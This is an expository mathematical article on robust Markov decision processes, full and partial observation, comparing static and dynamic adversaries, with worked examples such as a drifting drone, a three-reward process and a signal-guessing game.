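# Static and dynamic adversaries in robust reinforcement learning, with and without full observation

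## Decision processes with uncertain probabilities

Robust reinforcement learning studies how an agent should act when it has only a rough idea of how its environment will respond. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to collect as much reward as it can in one environment. Robust methods aim for a guarantee that holds across a range of environments. To get this guarantee, researchers imagine an adversary, conventionally called "nature", that picks whatever in the range hurts the agent most. A static adversary keeps each choice for the whole run, while a dynamic adversary may choose again at every visit to a state. The model was developed in operations research, artificial intelligence and formal methods (the use of mathematics to prove properties of systems). *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues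 (2024), reports that most papers do not specify which adversary they assume.

### States, actions and rewards

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition function $T$, where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a shopkeeper, the state might be the number of items on the shelf, while the action is the size of tonight's order and the reward is tomorrow's expected profit. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

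A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps everything the agent has seen so far to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises.

There are two common ways to score a policy. Over a finite horizon of $K$ steps, its value is the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$:

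$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

Over an infinite horizon that sum could grow without limit, so each reward is worth less the later it comes, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) interpret discounting as a chance of stopping. The expected discounted sum of rewards equals the expected undiscounted sum in a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the process lasts ten steps on average, and a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

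If the agent knows $T$ and sees the state, it gains nothing by remembering the past. Under discounting, some memoryless, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Over a finite horizon, the agent also needs to know how many steps remain, because the best action on the last step is often a poor choice earlier.

### When the agent cannot see the state

A robot in an office building may have a perfect map and still not know which corridor it is in. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this situation. It adds to the MDP a set $Z$ of observations and a function $O$ that gives the probability of each observation, depending on the state the agent has reached and the action that took it there. The agent receives the observation and never the state itself. All it has to go on is its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far:

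$$h_t = (z_0, a_0, z_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

A policy in a POMDP maps such histories to distributions over actions. A memoryless policy here uses only the latest observation $z_t$, and it can do badly, as a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows. Four squares lie in a row. The third from the left is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays where it is. The agent should go east from the two squares on the left and west from the square at the right-hand end, but a memoryless policy must treat all three alike. If the policy is always to go east, an agent at the right-hand end stays there until a move fails and takes it west to the goal. Randomising between east and west helps somewhat.

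Memory helps more. Suppose the agent starts with equal odds of being in each of the three ordinary squares and goes east twice without meeting the goal. The probability that it is at the right-hand end rises from 0.333 to 0.45 and then to 0.736. Another move east would now reach the goal with probability about 0.22, and a move west with probability about 0.68. The agent's latest observation is the same as at the start, so it needs the history to work out that it should turn round.

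A belief is a probability distribution over the states, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. An agent that knows all the probabilities can act on its current belief alone, because the rest of the history adds no information about the current state.

### Nature and the robust value

The agent rarely knows all the probabilities. $T$ has to be estimated from records of past transitions, and the estimate will be somewhat wrong. In *Robust dynamic programming*, one of the founding papers of the field, Iyengar (2002) observed that it was common to ignore this error and compute the best policy as if the estimate were exact. The best policy can be quite sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, so ignoring the error can reduce the reward a good deal. Iyengar proposed giving each state-action pair a set of possible distributions instead of a single one.

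An uncertainty set is the collection of all probability assignments that the modeller is prepared to consider. A simple way to build one from data, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, uses as his opening example, is to take the estimated transition function $\hat{P}$ and admit everything close to it:

$$\mathcal{P} = \left\{ P : |P(s,a,s') - \hat{P}(s,a,s')| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } s, a, s' \right\}$$

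The margin $\epsilon$ can be wider for transitions with few observations. A robust MDP replaces the known transition function of an MDP with an uncertainty set. If the method of building the set captures the true probabilities 95 per cent of the time, then the policy that is best in the worst case will earn at least its worst-case value in at least 95 per cent of cases. This guarantee covers estimation error, which more data would reduce, shrinking the set. Suilen and colleagues warn that this shrinking is an extra assumption, not part of the definition of a robust MDP.

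Nature now enters as a second player. The agent picks actions through its policy $\pi$, and nature picks probabilities from the uncertainty set through a policy of its own, $\theta$. Nature's aim is the exact opposite of the agent's, which makes the game zero-sum. Let $V^{\pi,\theta}$ be the expected reward, finite-horizon or discounted, when the two policies meet. The worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ is the lowest reward to which nature can hold it, and the robust value is the highest worst-case value that any agent policy can reach:

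$$V^{*} = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \inf_{\theta \in \Theta} \; V^{\pi,\theta}$$

"Sup" and "inf" are the careful versions of "maximum" and "minimum", for cases where a player can come as close as it likes to a best value without quite attaining it. The order of the two matters. The agent commits to a complete policy, and nature replies in full knowledge of that policy, though not of how the agent's random draws will fall. (Who moves first within a single step is a separate matter.)

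A one-step choice shows how cautious this makes the agent. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 5, and another gives 10 with a probability that nature may set anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The second action has an expected reward of 6 at the middle of the interval but only 4 in the worst case, so the robust agent chooses the first.

$\Pi$ contains all the agent's policies, including those that use the whole history. $\Theta$ contains whatever nature may do, which differs between a static and a dynamic adversary. The formula and the uncertainty set are the same for both, which is partly why it is so easy to write a paper without stating which adversary is assumed.

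In a robust POMDP, nature picks the probabilities and the agent sees only observations. Nature may pick the observation probabilities too, but *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can always be rewritten, with a larger set of states, so that only the transitions are uncertain. The agent can no longer rely on the belief as it would in an ordinary POMDP, because Bayes' rule requires the transition probabilities. Nature now controls those, so the same history can be compatible with many different beliefs.

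### Which of nature's choices are linked

An uncertainty set may let nature choose each probability separately, or it may make some probabilities depend on others. In their survey, Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with a model of three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2. In state 0 the agent can take action $a$, which leads to state 1 with probability $x_{0a1}$ and otherwise back to state 0, or action $b$, which leads to state 1 with probability $x_{0b1}$ and otherwise to state 2. State 2 offers one action, which leads to state 0 with probability $x_{2a0}$ and otherwise back to state 2. Nature chooses these three probabilities, and the survey gives three sets from which it might choose them.

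| Set | $x_{0a1}$ | $x_{0b1}$ | $x_{2a0}$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{U}_1$ | in [0.1, 0.9] | in [0.1, 0.9] | in [0.1, 0.9] | (s,a)-rectangular |
| $\mathcal{U}_2$ | in [0.1, 0.4] | equal to $2x_{0a1}$ | in [0.1, 0.9] | s-rectangular |
| $\mathcal{U}_3$ | in [0.1, 0.4] | equal to $2x_{0a1}$ | equal to $x_{0a1}$ | non-rectangular |

Suppose nature sets $x_{0a1}$ to 0.3. Under $\mathcal{U}_1$, it can still give the other two any values in their intervals, for instance 0.1 and 0.8. Under $\mathcal{U}_2$, $x_{0b1}$ must be 0.6 because the two actions in state 0 share a parameter, but nature can still choose $x_{2a0}$ freely within its interval. Under $\mathcal{U}_3$, $x_{0b1}$ must be 0.6 and $x_{2a0}$ must be 0.3.

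Formally, a set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair, and s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{U}_{(s,a)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{U} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{U}_{(s)}$$

The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes is the set of points whose two coordinates vary independently. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, and a set that is not s-rectangular is called non-rectangular. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits the (s,a) form to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, both in 2005, and the looser s form to Wiesemann and co-authors in 2013. Grand-Clément offers a quick test for a model drawn as a graph. The set is not s-rectangular if the same unknown parameter appears on arrows out of two different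 states, or if some constraint connects the parameters of two states.

The links matter because they restrain nature. One of Grand-Clément's examples, a game of a single step, can be adapted to show by how much. The agent starts in state X or state Y with probability one half each. In X its better action pays 1 with probability $1-p$ and nothing otherwise. In Y it can take a safe action that pays nothing, or a gamble that pays 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 with probability $1-p$. If nature may choose $p$ separately in the two states, it sets $p=1$ in X and $p=0$ in Y, and the agent can guarantee no more than 0. If the same $p$ has to serve in both, nature's two wishes conflict. The agent then takes the better action in X and tosses a fair coin between the safe action and the gamble in Y, and its expected reward is

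$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)\right] = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

whatever $p$ nature picks. A modeller who treats linked probabilities as independent would report a guarantee of 0 where the true one is a quarter.

Researchers often accept that loss to make computation easier. When the set is (s,a)-rectangular, nature's problem splits into a small minimisation for each state-action pair, and standard MDP methods work with little change. Iyengar relied on this assumption but wrote that it is not always appropriate. Physical faults are a clear case where it fits poorly. A robot's worn wheel slips in every room, so the model should have one slip probability, but an (s,a)-rectangular set lets nature choose a separate one for each room and action.

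Rectangularity in Iyengar's original sense applies across time as well as across states and actions, so nature's choice at a state-action pair must not limit its later choices, even at the same pair. Suilen and colleagues separate the question of whether nature's choices at different states and actions constrain one another from the question of whether its choice at a given pair binds it on the next visit. The same interval of probabilities is compatible with either answer to the second question.

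### A constant fault and a changing one

Bovy and colleagues use a delivery drone to illustrate the difference between an unknown fault that stays constant and one that changes during operation. Each time the drone moves, it may drift off course, and the operator knows only that the probability of drift lies between, say, 0.1 and 0.3. If a dented blade causes the drift, the probability stays the same for the whole flight. If wind causes it, the probability can be 0.1 over one street and 0.3 over the same street a minute later.

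Formally, the two problems have the same states, actions, rewards and interval. The operator wants to know the expected reward that a given flight policy guarantees, and which policy maximizes it. Since a wind that may change may also hold steady, the guarantee for the windy flight cannot be higher than the guarantee for the other. It may be lower, and this may depend on whether the drone knows its exact position or has only a rough estimate.

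## When the agent sees the full state

If the delivery drone always knows its exact position, the operator often doesn't need to know whether a dented blade or the wind is to blame. For discounted rewards and (s,a)-rectangular sets, the best guarantee is the same against a static adversary, like the blade, as against a dynamic one, like the wind. Iyengar reached this result at about the same time as Nilim and El Ghaoui, who worked independently and presented it in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of work they published in full in 2005. The result can fail when one of its several assumptions doesn't hold.

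### The two adversaries defined

Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of distributions from which nature may choose at the pair $(s,a)$. A static adversary picks one distribution for each pair and uses it at every visit:

$$p_{sa} \in \mathcal{P}(s,a) \quad \text{for each } (s,a)$$

A dynamic adversary picks a distribution for each history $h_t$ that ends in state $s$, and for each action $a$ that may follow:

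$$p_{h_t,a} \in \mathcal{P}(s,a) \quad \text{for each } h_t \text{ ending in } s, \text{ and each } a$$

Iyengar calls the two models "static" and "dynamic", while Nilim and El Ghaoui call them "stationary" and "time-varying" uncertainty. Their time-varying nature is slightly weaker than Iyengar's dynamic one, though, because it chooses the transition probabilities for every time step in advance and cannot react to the history. Against a memoryless agent this makes no difference, because the history then gives nature no useful information beyond the current state and the time.

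As with the wind and the dented blade, no guarantee is higher against a dynamic adversary than against a static one.

Both papers present the static model as the natural one for estimation error. Iyengar points out that if the true probabilities are constant and the agent merely has a poor estimate of them, an adversary that keeps changing them is the wrong model. He suggests that the choice can depend on the time scale. Traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, but a data packet can return to the same network node before the delays change. Nilim and El Ghaoui add that the static model also has a statistical advantage, since confidence sets are much easier to build for constant probabilities. But they found the static game hard to solve, so they settled for a compromise that is common in robust control. They build the set as if the probabilities were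 constant, then solve the dynamic game and treat the answer as a safe bound.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation, under which a state is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads. The robust version adds a minimisation over nature's choices:

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A} \left\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \right\}$$

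Iyengar derives this equation for the dynamic adversary. At each step, nature must choose a distribution for the present step and distributions for all later steps. If the present choice does not restrict the later ones, nature can minimise over the future first and then over the present, as the equation does. This is not obviously valid for a static adversary, because it must use the same distribution again if the agent returns to the same state.

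The equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses at $V$ differ by at most $\delta$ in any state, putting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the maximum and the minimum cannot widen a difference and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks it. A solution stays the same when put into the right-hand side, so the largest difference between any two solutions is at most $\gamma$ times itself and must be zero.

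### Why a second choice gains nature nothing

Suppose the agent follows a memoryless policy that takes action $d(s)$ in state $s$. Its worst-case value against a dynamic adversary satisfies a version of the equation without the maximum:

$$V_d(s) = R(s,d(s)) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,d(s))} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_d(s')$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the time or on how often the agent has visited $s$, because the agent's action and the value of each possible next state are the same at every visit. A distribution that is worst for the agent at one visit is therefore worst at every visit. We call one such distribution $\bar{p}_s$.

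Now let a static adversary fix $\bar{p}_s$ in every state. This produces an ordinary process with known probabilities, in which the value $W$ of the policy is the only solution of

$$W(s) = R(s,d(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar{p}_s(s')\, W(s')$$

But $V_d$ solves this equation too, because $\bar{p}_s$ attains the minimum in the equation before. So $W = V_d$, and a static adversary can do as much harm as a dynamic one. It can never do more, so the two worst-case values are equal. (Where a set has no exact minimiser, Iyengar takes a distribution within $\epsilon$ of the minimum and lets $\epsilon$ go to zero.)

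This is Iyengar's lemma. He credits Bagnell, Ng and Schneider with a 2001 version that covered optimal policies and convex sets (sets that contain every mixture of their members). Iyengar's version holds for every memoryless policy and does not need convexity.

A process with three states and no decisions for the agent can serve as a check. State $s$ gives a reward of 1 and moves to state A with a probability $p$ that nature chooses from [0.1, 0.9]; otherwise it stays at $s$. A gives no reward and moves to B, which gives a reward of 2 and returns to $s$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of A is $1.8 + 0.81\,V(s)$, which is less than $V(s)$ whenever $V(s)$ exceeds 9.47. If nature sets $p = 0.9$ at every visit, $V(s)$ is about 9.68 and the value of A is about 9.64. Moving to A is therefore always slightly worse for the agent than staying at $s$, so 0.9 is nature's best choice at every visit.

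The lemma covers only memoryless policies, but an agent with memory cannot achieve a higher robust value against a static adversary either, even though it can learn about the probabilities as it goes. To see this, let $V^*$ be the solution of the robust Bellman equation, and let nature fix, at each pair $(s,a)$, the distribution that minimises $\sum_{s'} p(s')V^*(s')$. In the resulting ordinary MDP, $V^*$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy can earn more than $V^*$, with or without memory, even if the agent is told the exact probabilities at the start. A memoryless policy already guarantees $V^*$, so the robust value is $V^*$ against either adversary. Iyengar remarks that memoryless policies are not optimal against a static adversary, and refers to "universal" policies, which adapt to what they observe, but this remark is incorrect if the criterion is the robust value.

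Nilim and El Ghaoui likewise state, as a corollary, that letting the agent's policy or nature's choices vary with time does not change the optimal value of the discounted, infinite-horizon problem. Iyengar's remark does hold in a weaker sense. If the true probabilities are constant but not the worst in the set, an agent that learns them may get more than its guaranteed value. Although the robust values are equal, a given policy with memory can still score differently against the two adversaries.

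### A fixed number of steps

The proof requires each next state to have the same value at every visit. With a finite horizon, that value usually changes with the number of steps left. For example, a state whose only reward is two steps away has no value when one step remains.

With the same three states, suppose the process starts in $s$ and stops after three undiscounted rewards. If it is still in $s$ at the second reward, nature has one more choice, with only one reward left after it. Staying in $s$ is then worth 1 and moving to A is worth 0, so the highest possible $p$ minimizes the agent's return. At the first choice, two rewards remain. Moving to A is now worth 2, because B comes next, while staying in $s$ is worth 1.1 even if nature's next choice is the worst one for the agent. The lowest possible $p$ therefore minimizes the return at the first choice.

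A dynamic adversary sets $p = 0.1$ and then $p = 0.9$, which gives

$$1 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1.1 = 2.19$$

A static adversary must use one $p$ for both choices. The expected total is then

$$1 + 2p + (1-p)(2-p) = 3 - p + p^2$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 2.75. Although the agent sees everything and the set is (s,a)-rectangular, the dynamic guarantee is about a fifth lower than the static one.

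This conflicts with how some of the later literature describes Iyengar's result. Bovy and colleagues cite the lemma as covering both finite-horizon and discounted rewards. In the 2004 revision of Iyengar's paper, the lemma appears in the part on infinite horizons and covers only discounted rewards. In his finite-horizon model, each time step has its own states and its own sets $\mathcal{P}_t(s,a)$, and he notes that the process never revisits a state-action pair. The two adversaries do coincide in such a model, but only because neither chooses more than once at any pair. In the example, "$s$ at the first step" and "$s$ at the second step" would become separate states. Even a static adversary could then set $p = 0.1$ in one and $p = 0.9$ in the other, and the answer would be 2.19. Adding the time to the state in this way, with an independent set for each copy, in effect switches to the dynamic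 adversary.

Nilim and El Ghaoui do not index states or uncertainty sets by time, so the three-reward example fits their finite-horizon model as it stands. They do not claim that the two values are equal there, only that the dynamic one is at least as bad for the agent. What they prove is that with discounting, the gap shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows, at a rate set by the discount factor. A short argument shows why. Let $S_K$ and $D_K$ be the static and dynamic robust values over $K$ steps, and suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Then

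$$D_K \;\le\; S_K \;\le\; S_\infty \;=\; D_\infty \;\le\; D_K + \frac{\gamma^K R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The second inequality holds because extra steps cannot reduce the total, and the last holds because the rewards after step $K$ add at most the final fraction to the total. The equality in the middle is the infinite-horizon result. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 2$, the gap is at most about 0.1 after 50 steps and 0.0005 after 100. After three steps the bound is over 14, which is too large to be useful. Without discounting, there is no bound of this kind.

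The distinction between static and dynamic adversaries matters only in models with cycles, since nature needs to face the same state-action pair twice. A horizon of three steps is long enough for it to matter, although Suilen and colleagues write in their survey that the horizon must be infinite.

### Sets that link actions or states

The proof also uses (s,a)-rectangularity. In an s-rectangular set, one choice by nature has to serve all the actions in a state, and the usual assumption is that nature does not see which action the agent has just taken. The agent may then gain by randomising, much as one does in rock-paper-scissors. If $q$ is the agent's distribution over actions and $\mathcal{U}_{(s)}$ is nature's set at state $s$, the equation becomes

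$$V(s) = \max_{q} \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{U}_{(s)}} \sum_{a} q(a)\left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\, V(s') \right]$$

For a fixed memoryless policy, the earlier argument applies in each state because $q$ and $V$ are the same at each visit, so nature's best reply is too. Extending the argument to agents with memory requires a single choice by nature in each state that keeps every $q$ at or below $V(s)$. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees such a choice if $\mathcal{U}_{(s)}$ is convex and compact (closed and bounded). Consistent with this, the survey reports that for such sets and discounted rewards, nature loses nothing by being memoryless. Without convexity, such a choice may not exist, and an agent with memory can sometimes do better by working out which member of the set it faces.

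Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, classified uncertainty sets by the kind of policy the agent needs and by how hard it is to compute a given policy's worst-case value. In the survey's table, their results are for discounted reward and a static adversary. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, unless P equals NP, which is conjectured to be false.

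| Uncertainty set | Policies that suffice | Computing a worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, (s,a)-rectangular | Memoryless, deterministic | Polynomial time |
| Convex, s-rectangular | Memoryless, randomised | Polynomial time |
| Convex, non-rectangular | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, (s,a)-rectangular | Memoryless, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, s-rectangular | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
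| Non-convex, non-rectangular | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |

Non-convex (s,a)-rectangular sets are often easier to handle than their entry implies. The hardness comes from nature's minimisation at a single pair, which can be difficult if the set has an awkward shape. If the set is a list of $K$ candidate distributions, nature can try them all, and Nilim and El Ghaoui note that their algorithm then takes only $K$ times as long as the ordinary one.

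Links between states are harder to handle, because nature can no longer minimise one state at a time. The static three-reward game is a small example. Once the time is part of the state, a static adversary has to use the same $p$ in two different states, so its set is non-rectangular. This is why its best choice was 0.5, in the middle of the interval, even though the best choice for each step alone was at one of the ends. Non-rectangularity also makes it less surprising that Nilim and El Ghaoui found the static finite-horizon game hard.

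Ignoring such links can make the worst-case value much too low, even where the process never visits a state twice. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces first whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportion, so a bet that pays 1 on red is worth 1/3. A rectangular model ignores the fact that there is only one urn and lets nature choose the proportion separately for each announcement. For the first, nature can make all 60 balls green, so that the chance of "not green" is only 1/3. For the second, it can make all 60 blue, so that the chance of red given "not green" is also 1/3. The bet is then worth only 1/9. A static adversary gives the same value as a dynamic one here, because the process visits each state at most once.

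Links between states also explain why the agent may need memory. Suppose nature chooses a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, which can be anything from 0 to 1 and is unknown to the agent. The coin is tossed twice, and the agent receives 1 if the results differ. The agent then bets on a third toss and wins another 1 if it is right. If the agent cannot remember the earlier tosses, nature can choose a coin that always lands on the side the agent bets on less often, which keeps the expected total to at most ½. An agent that remembers the first toss can bet that the third will match it. It then receives the first payment with probability $2p(1-p)$ and wins the bet with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A more biased coin makes the first payment less likely but raises the chance of winning the bet by the same amount, so the agent's expected total is 1 for every $p$.

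### Long-run averages

The remaining assumption is that rewards are discounted. Many applications, such as a server that handles requests for years, call for the long-run average reward per step instead. The agent still needs only a memoryless, deterministic policy for (s,a)-rectangular sets, but for s-rectangular sets a policy that keeps track of the time can do strictly better than any memoryless one.

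A version of the Big Match, a well-known stochastic game, shows how. In each round the agent waits or stops, and nature sets a probability $q$ between 0 and 1 without seeing the agent's choice. If the agent waits, it receives 1 with probability $1-q$ and 0 otherwise, and the game continues. If it stops, it receives 1 in that round and every later one with probability $q$, and otherwise 0 in all of them.

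A memoryless agent has the same chance of stopping in each round. If that chance is above zero, the agent is certain to stop sooner or later, and nature holds the average to 0 with $q = 0$. If the agent never stops, nature does the same with $q = 1$. Now let the agent toss a fair coin in the first round to decide whether to stop, and wait for ever if it does not. Against a static adversary its average is

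$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ may be. A dynamic adversary that knows this policy sets $q = 0$ in the first round and $q = 1$ from then on, and the average drops to 0. Game theorists have known since the 1960s that the agent can get as close to ½ as it likes even against such an opponent, but to do so it has to keep adjusting its chance of stopping to the payments so far.

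With discounting, the agent needs none of this. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the largest possible total is 10, and an agent that stops with probability 1/11 in every round has an expected total of exactly 5, no matter how nature sets $q$ or how often it changes $q$. The right stopping probability is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the limit the agent never stops, and nature can hold the total of a memoryless policy that never stops to 0.

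## Why the two adversaries differ when the state is hidden

With full observation and discounted rewards, the agent can reach the robust value without memory, and nature gains nothing from memory either. An agent that cannot see the state usually needs memory, so its action in a given state depends on earlier events, and a nature that remembers the same events can exploit this. As a result, the static and dynamic robust values can differ, even in a process that ends after one decision and never visits a state twice.

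### The step that fails

The proof for the fully observed case needs each next state to have the same value at every visit, which holds for a memoryless policy. Now let the agent keep a memory $m$, which may be its whole history or some summary of it. It takes action $d(m)$, and when the process reaches $s'$ it combines the new observation with $m$ to form a new memory $m'$. Against a dynamic adversary that sees everything that happens, the policy's worst-case value satisfies

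$$V_d(s,m) = R(s,d(m)) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,d(m))} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_d(s',m')$$

The value of the next state now depends on what the agent remembers when it arrives. If the agent goes left in $s'$ after one history and right after another, $s'$ may be worth more after the first history than after the second. The distribution that attains the minimum can therefore change with the memory $m$, even if the action is the same. A dynamic adversary can pick the worst distribution for each memory, while a static adversary must use the same distribution for all of them. Bovy and colleagues explain that Iyengar's argument fails because memoryless policies no longer suffice for the agent, so nature may benefit from changing its choice.

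Nature does not always need the full history to do this. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) ask how far a sensor's error rates can drift before a given policy's value falls below a required level. In their "sticky" case, the error depends only on the state and action. In the "non-sticky" case, it may also depend on the history. For a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes, they prove that nature loses nothing in the non-sticky case by tracking only the agent's current node. The rest of the history has no effect on what the agent will do next.

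When the state is hidden, the two adversaries can differ only if the agent uses memory. Suppose the observation is a fixed function of the state, and the policy uses only the latest observation. The policy is then a memoryless policy of the fully observed process that behaves the same way in all states with the same observation. For discounted rewards and (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets, Iyengar's lemma implies that its worst-case value is the same against both adversaries.

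### The dynamic value is never higher

A dynamic adversary, like the wind, may also hold steady. Let $\Theta_{\text{stat}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{dyn}}$ be the policies open to nature in the two models. Then $\Theta_{\text{stat}} \subseteq \Theta_{\text{dyn}}$, and for every agent policy $\pi$

$$\inf_{\theta \in \Theta_{\text{dyn}}} V^{\pi,\theta} \;\le\; \inf_{\theta \in \Theta_{\text{stat}}} V^{\pi,\theta}$$

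because adding options can only lower the smallest value that nature can reach. No policy, then, has a lower worst-case value against the static adversary than against the dynamic one. The right-hand side is itself at most the static robust value $V^*_{\text{stat}}$, whatever $\pi$ may be. Taking the highest left-hand side over all policies gives

$$V^*_{\text{dyn}} \le V^*_{\text{stat}}$$

The proof does not depend on rectangularity, discounting or what the agent observes. It requires both models to have the same uncertainty set, rewards, horizon, information for each player and order of moves within a step, so that they differ only in whether nature can choose again. If an operator knows that wind makes the drone drift with a probability between 0.15 and 0.25, and that a dented blade does so with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the inequality does not apply because the uncertainty sets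 differ. The dented blade could well be more harmful, even though its effect is constant.

Suilen (2026) calls the value against a dynamic adversary a "conservative lower bound" in the slides of a seminar talk, *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. An operator who plans for wind (a dynamic adversary) when the real problem is a dented blade (a static one) still has a valid guarantee, though it may be lower than necessary. The guarantee may be false if the operator plans for a dented blade and the real problem is wind.

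### A guessing game

A small game gives a numerical example of both mistakes. The agent sees signal 1 or signal 2 with equal probability. The hidden state is $s$ after signal 1, and either $s$ or $s'$ with equal probability after signal 2. From $s$, the world moves to X with a probability $p$ that nature picks from $[0,1]$, and otherwise to Y. From $s'$, it always moves to Y'. The agent, which cannot tell X, Y and Y' apart, then makes a single guess. Guess $a$ wins 1 in X, guess $b$ wins 1 in Y or Y', and a wrong guess wins nothing.

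After signal 2, the world reaches X with probability $p/2$, because the hidden state must have been $s$ and the move must then have gone to X. This gives the following chances of winning.

| Signal | Guess $a$ wins with probability | Guess $b$ wins with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| 2 | $p/2$ | $1-p/2$ |

A static adversary must fix one $p$ for $s$ before the coin flip. Suppose the agent guesses $a$ with probability ¾ after signal 1 and always guesses $b$ after signal 2. Its expected reward is

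$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-p)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right] = \tfrac{5}{8} = 0.625$$

whatever $p$ nature picks. No policy can guarantee more. If nature sets $p = ½$, either guess wins with probability ½ after signal 1, and the better guess wins with probability ¾ after signal 2, for an average of 0.625. This is the static robust value.

A dynamic adversary can choose $p$ after seeing the signal, so it sets $p = ½$ after signal 1 and $p = 1$ after signal 2. In both cases $a$ and $b$ are equally likely to win, so every policy earns 0.5. The agent can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a fair coin after signal 1 and guessing $b$ after signal 2. The coin toss wins half the time for any $p$, and $b$ wins with probability $1-p/2$, which is never below ½. The dynamic robust value is therefore 0.5.

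Each policy also has a worst-case value against the adversary it was not designed for. The policy that is best against the static adversary guesses $a$ too often after signal 1, and a dynamic adversary exploits this by setting $p = 0$, which leaves the agent a ¼ chance of winning. After signal 2, the adversary sets $p = 1$ and leaves a ½ chance, so the average is 0.375. The coin-tossing policy does no better than 0.5 against a static adversary, which can choose $p = 1$.

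| Agent's policy | Worst case, static adversary | Worst case, dynamic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ with probability ¾ after signal 1, $b$ after signal 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Fair coin after signal 1, $b$ after signal 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Planning for the wrong adversary lowers an agent's worst-case value by 0.125, whether the actual adversary is static or dynamic. If the agent plans for a static adversary but faces a dynamic one, the guarantee it computes is also too high, at 0.625 instead of 0.375.

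The static guarantee depends on a hedge between the two signals. In the equation above, a high $p$ helps the agent after signal 1 and hurts it by the same amount after signal 2. The agent's ¾ makes these effects cancel, so a static adversary, which must use the same $p$ after both signals, cannot gain by changing it. A dynamic adversary chooses a low $p$ after signal 1 and a high $p$ after signal 2, so the hedge fails. The hedge also makes sense only before the signal arrives. If the agent recalculated its guess after seeing signal 1, it would toss a fair coin, which complicates planning against a static adversary.

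The hedge also requires the agent to remember the signal. An agent that forgets it has to guess $a$ with the same probability $g$ after either signal. Nature's best choice is then $p = 1$ after both signals when $g$ is below ½, and $p = 0$ after both when $g$ is above ½. A dynamic adversary gains nothing by choosing $p$ separately for each signal, so it does no more harm than a static one. The best policy without memory is $g = ½$, which guarantees 0.5. Remembering the signal therefore raises the guarantee by 0.125 against a static adversary but doesn't raise it against a dynamic one.

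If the agent could see whether it was in X, Y or Y', it would always guess right, and both robust values would be 1.

### Memory without revisits

With full observation, the distinction between static and dynamic adversaries mattered only in models with cycles. The guessing game has no cycles, so nature never changes a choice it has already used. Its whole advantage comes from making its choice in $s$ depend on the earlier signal.

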